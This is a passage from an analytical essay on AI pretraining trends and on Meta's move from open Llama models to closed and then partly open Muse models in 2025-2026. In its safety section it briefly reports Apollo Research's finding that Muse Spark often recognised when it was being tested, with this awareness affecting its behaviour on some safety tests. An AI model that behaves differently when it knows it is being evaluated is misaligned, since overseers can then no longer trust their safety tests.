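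These figures are the strongest evidence for a scaling slowdown. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite coming out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later stages of training. A claim in May 2025 that pretraining had stalled would have been roughly right about OpenAI's main models.

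The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the GPT-5.5 model OpenAI released 14 months later. GPT-4.5 was a larger model, and it did predict text better. This counts against Lockwood's claim about scaling laws, but not against his complaint about the price.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with a general limit on pretraining in 2024 or 2025.

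The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for both the flat stretch and the drop. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and drew on computing capacity it had been unable to use. gw considers this the hypothesis to beat but does not claim to know it is right. If it is, OpenAI's stall was much like Meta's, because both companies had the chips for a bigger run but could not make it work.

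The curve should be read with caution because OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Kaplan (2026) shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, so steady improvement in pretraining is not unique to OpenAI.

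Lower loss also doesn't always bring a matching gain in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the sharp break in OpenAI's curve doesn't appear in two capability indices, and that METR has suggested models differ in how well they use multiple tokens of output. Meta's staff could therefore have been disappointed by a model that predicted text better than its predecessors.

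### Meta's next attempt

Meta's later work comes closest to testing the explanation that it made mistakes. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the first model from Meta's superintelligence division in April 2026, after the company had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining process. Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to them and used it to estimate the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It concluded that it could match Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

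If that is accurate, changing the recipe helped far more than Behemoth's extra computation did. The improvement is also much faster than normal. Multiplying Dwarkesh Patel and Han's two figures gives a gain of about 44 times over six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take more than three and a half years, but Meta got it within a year of releasing Maverick. Some of this must have been catching up, which means the Llama 4 recipe was poor by the standards of its time. The areas Meta says it improved (architecture, optimisation and data selection) also overlap heavily with the faults SemiAnalysis listed.

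The number is Meta's own, and Fortune (2026) and The Decoder repeat it without an independent test. The baseline is also ambiguous, because Maverick learned partly from Behemoth and Meta does not say whether it counted any of Behemoth's computation as part of Maverick's. If it did, the saving overstates the improvement in the training recipe.

Muse Spark was nonetheless a strong model. According to The Decoder, the testing service Artificial Analysis said that Meta had closed the gap with the leading labs in a single release. *Life After Llama* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked the model fourth on its general index. Muse Spark was weaker at extended work. It scored 1,427 on a benchmark of professional tasks, against 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,676 for GPT-5.4, and Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks that an AI must carry out on its own.

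Meta's own errors, made worse by the field's turn to reasoning, therefore explain Behemoth better than a general limit on scaling does. Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's parameter count, so its results can't show how a well-trained model of Behemoth's size would have performed. Matching Maverick with less compute also doesn't show that Meta could use the saved compute to train a much larger model successfully. Meta said in April that larger models were in development and called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder". According to Fortune, each generation is supposed to validate the last before Meta goes further. SemiAnalysis thought Behemoth had lacked this discipline.

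## Whether Meta retreated from open weights

For sixteen months after releasing Scout and Maverick, Meta published no new weights in its main line of language models. It then released two open models within ten weeks, but by then it was reserving its strongest models for its own products and paying customers. Readers who took the July 2025 report as the end of Zuckerberg's policy were therefore right only about Meta's best models.

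### A warning and two leaks

At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the Times report, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", his term for a very capable AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a possible sign that Meta was preparing to become less open.

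Zuckerberg had already made this caveat in 2024, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta might withhold a model whose abilities had changed qualitatively. He was answering an interviewer's questions then, but in the 2025 letter he volunteered the point, and he applied it to the technology his new division was created to build. He still gave no threshold, so almost any later release would have been consistent with the letter.

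The first report of a specific closed model came in December. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) described Zuckerberg as steering the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. Anonymous sources expected a model code-named Avocado "sometime next spring" and said Meta might keep it closed and sell access.

Like Behemoth, Avocado was reportedly delayed. In March 2026 the New York Times, citing three people, reported that its release had slipped from mid-March to May at the earliest. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model had beaten Meta's previous one and Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but could not match Gemini 3.0. Meta's leaders had also discussed temporarily licensing Gemini.

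Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, and Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, identified it as Avocado. The launch came more than three weeks before the earliest date the Times's sources had given. The sources may have described the plan correctly in March, and Meta may then have changed it. A leaked date shows only what was planned at the time, so the internal targets that the Journal reported for Behemoth deserve the same caution.

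The leaks were more reliable about what Meta was building than about release dates. Avocado was closed, as reported. The Times report had also mentioned a successor called Watermelon, which Meta launched in October as Muse Wonder.

### The closed model

At launch, people could use Muse Spark only in the Meta AI app and on its website, though Meta planned to bring it to WhatsApp, Instagram and its other products. A few partners got a private preview of an interface for developers. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, pointed out that this limited access made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

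Muse Spark was the first new flagship language model that Meta launched without releasing the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights, which is too strong because Meta had already used closed models in its products. According to *Life After Llama*, developers who had built on Llama were worried. Osmani, who writes about software engineering, thought that many people felt the closed release as a loss. He sympathized with Meta because competition, safety and regulation gave it reasons for caution, but he hoped the company would reconsider.

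Meta presented the closure as temporary. On launch day, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Two days earlier, Axios had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to offer open versions eventually, once it had held some pieces back and checked that they added no new safety risks. The sources also said Wang intended to keep some of the largest models proprietary. Meta's actions over the next six months fit this account well.

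### The open models

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, which would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta reduced this to less than 20 gigabytes, partly by storing each parameter in four bits, so that the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained the model on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models.

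Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing open models, lists Glimmer's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence with no limit on a user's size and no rule about naming derivative models. On paper, this made Glimmer more open than any Llama model. Griffin and Wagner (2026) noted in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that users still did not get everything that went into making it. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

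On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. This was a much bigger concession than Glimmer, because Spark 1.2 was the company's most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that the weights would follow "in the next few weeks".

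They took more than nine weeks, and in the meantime Meta launched better models twice. On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to open it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's paid interface and its coding tool, Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full. Meta would not say whether it would open either. "We're still committed to open source," Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

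Three days later, Meta released the promised weights as Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It is about twice the size of the largest Llama model Meta released. Meta made it by adding safety training to Spark 1.2. The company had promised in August to open its best model, but by the October release it had developed a better one.

| Date | Meta's strongest launched model | Newest Meta language model with open weights |
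|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Maverick | Scout and Maverick |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Scout and Maverick |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Glimmer |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Glimmer |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Glimmer |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open |

### The licence on Muse Spark Open

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a new Muse Model License for the larger model instead of Apache 2.0. The license has "limited commercial terms," and Meta said many developers would pay nothing.

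Mainly large companies that resell the model may have to pay. A company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives the limit as $20 million a month across the whole business, which is twelve times as high. A hosting company would reach either limit long before it had 700 million monthly users, the threshold in the Llama 4 licence, which affected only a few very large companies.

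Riley reads the clause to mean that a company of any size can build the model into its own software without paying. The clause is close to what Zuckerberg wanted in 2024, when he spoke of taking a share if cloud companies resold Llama.

As with Llama, products must also carry a label saying they use the model, and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. Lambert adds that the terms cover the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure whether it is safe to train other models on them. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but he considers the complexity an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

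### How far behind the open model was

Judging by Meta's own releases, the delay was short. Meta released Spark 1.2 as a closed model in August, and developers could download a version of it in October. Lambert estimates that the extra safety training lowered the score on Artificial Analysis's general index by only about one point.

The gap in ability was larger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the scores of publicly available closed models. It found that Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, led the American open models. Muse Spark Open therefore held the title in Meta's headline for less than seven weeks.

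Raschka's figures also imply that Muse Spark Open trailed closed models by at least 128 days when Meta released its weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score by 9 June, 128 days before that release and 177 days before 3 December. Spark Open ranks below Ergo, so some closed model must have matched it by 9 June. Llama 3.1 trailed closed models by only 71 days when Meta released it in 2024.

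Muse Wonder was close to the best closed models. Lambert ranked it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. The gap between Meta's own open and closed models in October was therefore probably also around four months or more of industry progress. That is a long time for a programmer choosing a model, but Muse Spark Open was still useful. In Meta's tests, it beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools, though it trailed several Chinese open models at coding.

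### Why Meta closed its best models

Money is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Bloomberg's sources described a paid model four months before Muse Spark appeared, and Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. Zuckerberg had conceded in 2024 that giving a model away would be harder to justify if the model became the product. By October 2026 Meta was charging for its best models and limiting who could resell an older one, roughly in line with that reasoning.

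Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models instead of charging as much as it could, and Zuckerberg attacked other labs' prices for their "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. But Meta still needs customers to buy from it, and if it published the weights of its best model without conditions, hosting companies could undercut it.

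A second explanation is that Meta no longer wanted to help competitors. Nolan noted in 2025 that rivals can copy or adapt an open model. DeepSeek did so in January 2025, when it released two models made by training Llama on the output of R1. These were a minor part of DeepSeek's work, however, since it built R1 from its own V3.

Meta's later statements also don't fit this explanation well. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation on the grounds that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). American officials and some of Meta's rivals wanted to restrict the practice. Wang said he expected and welcomed Chinese developers' use of Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg's argument was convenient for Meta, which was still catching up and had more to learn from other companies' models than to lose from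 imitation. It is also hard to reconcile with a licence that places conditions on the output of Meta's own model.

Wang has publicly given safety as all or part of the reason. He said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. He was describing a general policy, six months after Meta withheld the first Muse Spark, and did not name a test that the model had failed.

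The results Meta published in April were mixed but did not stop the launch. Muse Spark refused 98% of the requests that one benchmark's designers thought might help someone make a biological weapon. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark was more likely to recognise that it was being tested than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a small share of safety tests, but called it "not a blocking concern for release".

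A company can reasonably judge a model safe to offer as a service but unsafe to release with open weights. People who have the weights can train the refusals out, as Zuckerberg had acknowledged in 2024, so a 98% refusal rate offers little protection once the weights are public. But safety concerns don't easily explain what Meta did next. It withheld Muse Spark's weights in April, then released the weights of an improved version in October. Meta had added safety training in between and said that the model met the thresholds in its risk framework, but outsiders can remove that training too. Meta's commercial position had also changed, because by October it had a better model to sell.

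Safety may still have determined how Meta opened the model and how long it took. Revenue better explains which model it chose.

### Why it started opening them again

Competition from China probably explains why Meta came back to open weights. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (21 August 2026) that open models had just had two breakout months. They judged two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and one other new American model.

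This left Meta with little to lose by publishing weights. A closed model that is slightly worse than a free one is hard to sell, and Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open behind both GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Meta could also gain developers by opening it, since Lambert has found that they adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and ability.

Zuckerberg made the argument in national terms, opposing restrictions on foreign open models and writing that "our goal should be for American open source models to be the best globally", which he said required the government to remove obstacles. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he also returned to the theme of his 2024 essay and called the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe "inherently problematic". Nolan gave a less flattering account in 2026, in which Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure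 investors and have a political argument for government support. These motives are compatible, and all of them are stronger for a company that is behind its competitors.

European law is a weaker explanation for the October release. Kitson links the release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork. But the exemption covers only truly open-source models that don't pose systemic risk. Muse Spark Open's licence makes it doubtful that the model counts as open source, and its size and ability may mean that it poses systemic risk.

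### Whether it was a reversal

Journalists have described Meta as changing course in both directions. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) wrote that Muse Spark broke the pattern Llama had set. In October, Chen's (2026) headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, presented closed models as the policy and the open one as a departure from it.

From its spokesperson's July 2025 statement to Wang's remark about its most advanced technology, Meta has maintained that it always kept some models back. The spokesperson's statement was true, and Meta has since released the mix of open and closed models the spokesperson described. But Wang's remark does not describe the Llama years well. Llama 3.1 was the largest model Meta had launched, and the company published all of it. When Meta announced Llama 4, Zuckerberg still spoke of building the world's leading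 AI and open-sourcing it.

The models Meta withheld in those years were mostly variants for its own products. Since April 2026, it has launched every new top model with closed weights. Other companies have also become less open, including Alibaba, which Axios reported had kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary after years of releasing such models openly. Zuckerberg suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Kitson, who reported the remark, noted that it contrasted with Meta's approach.
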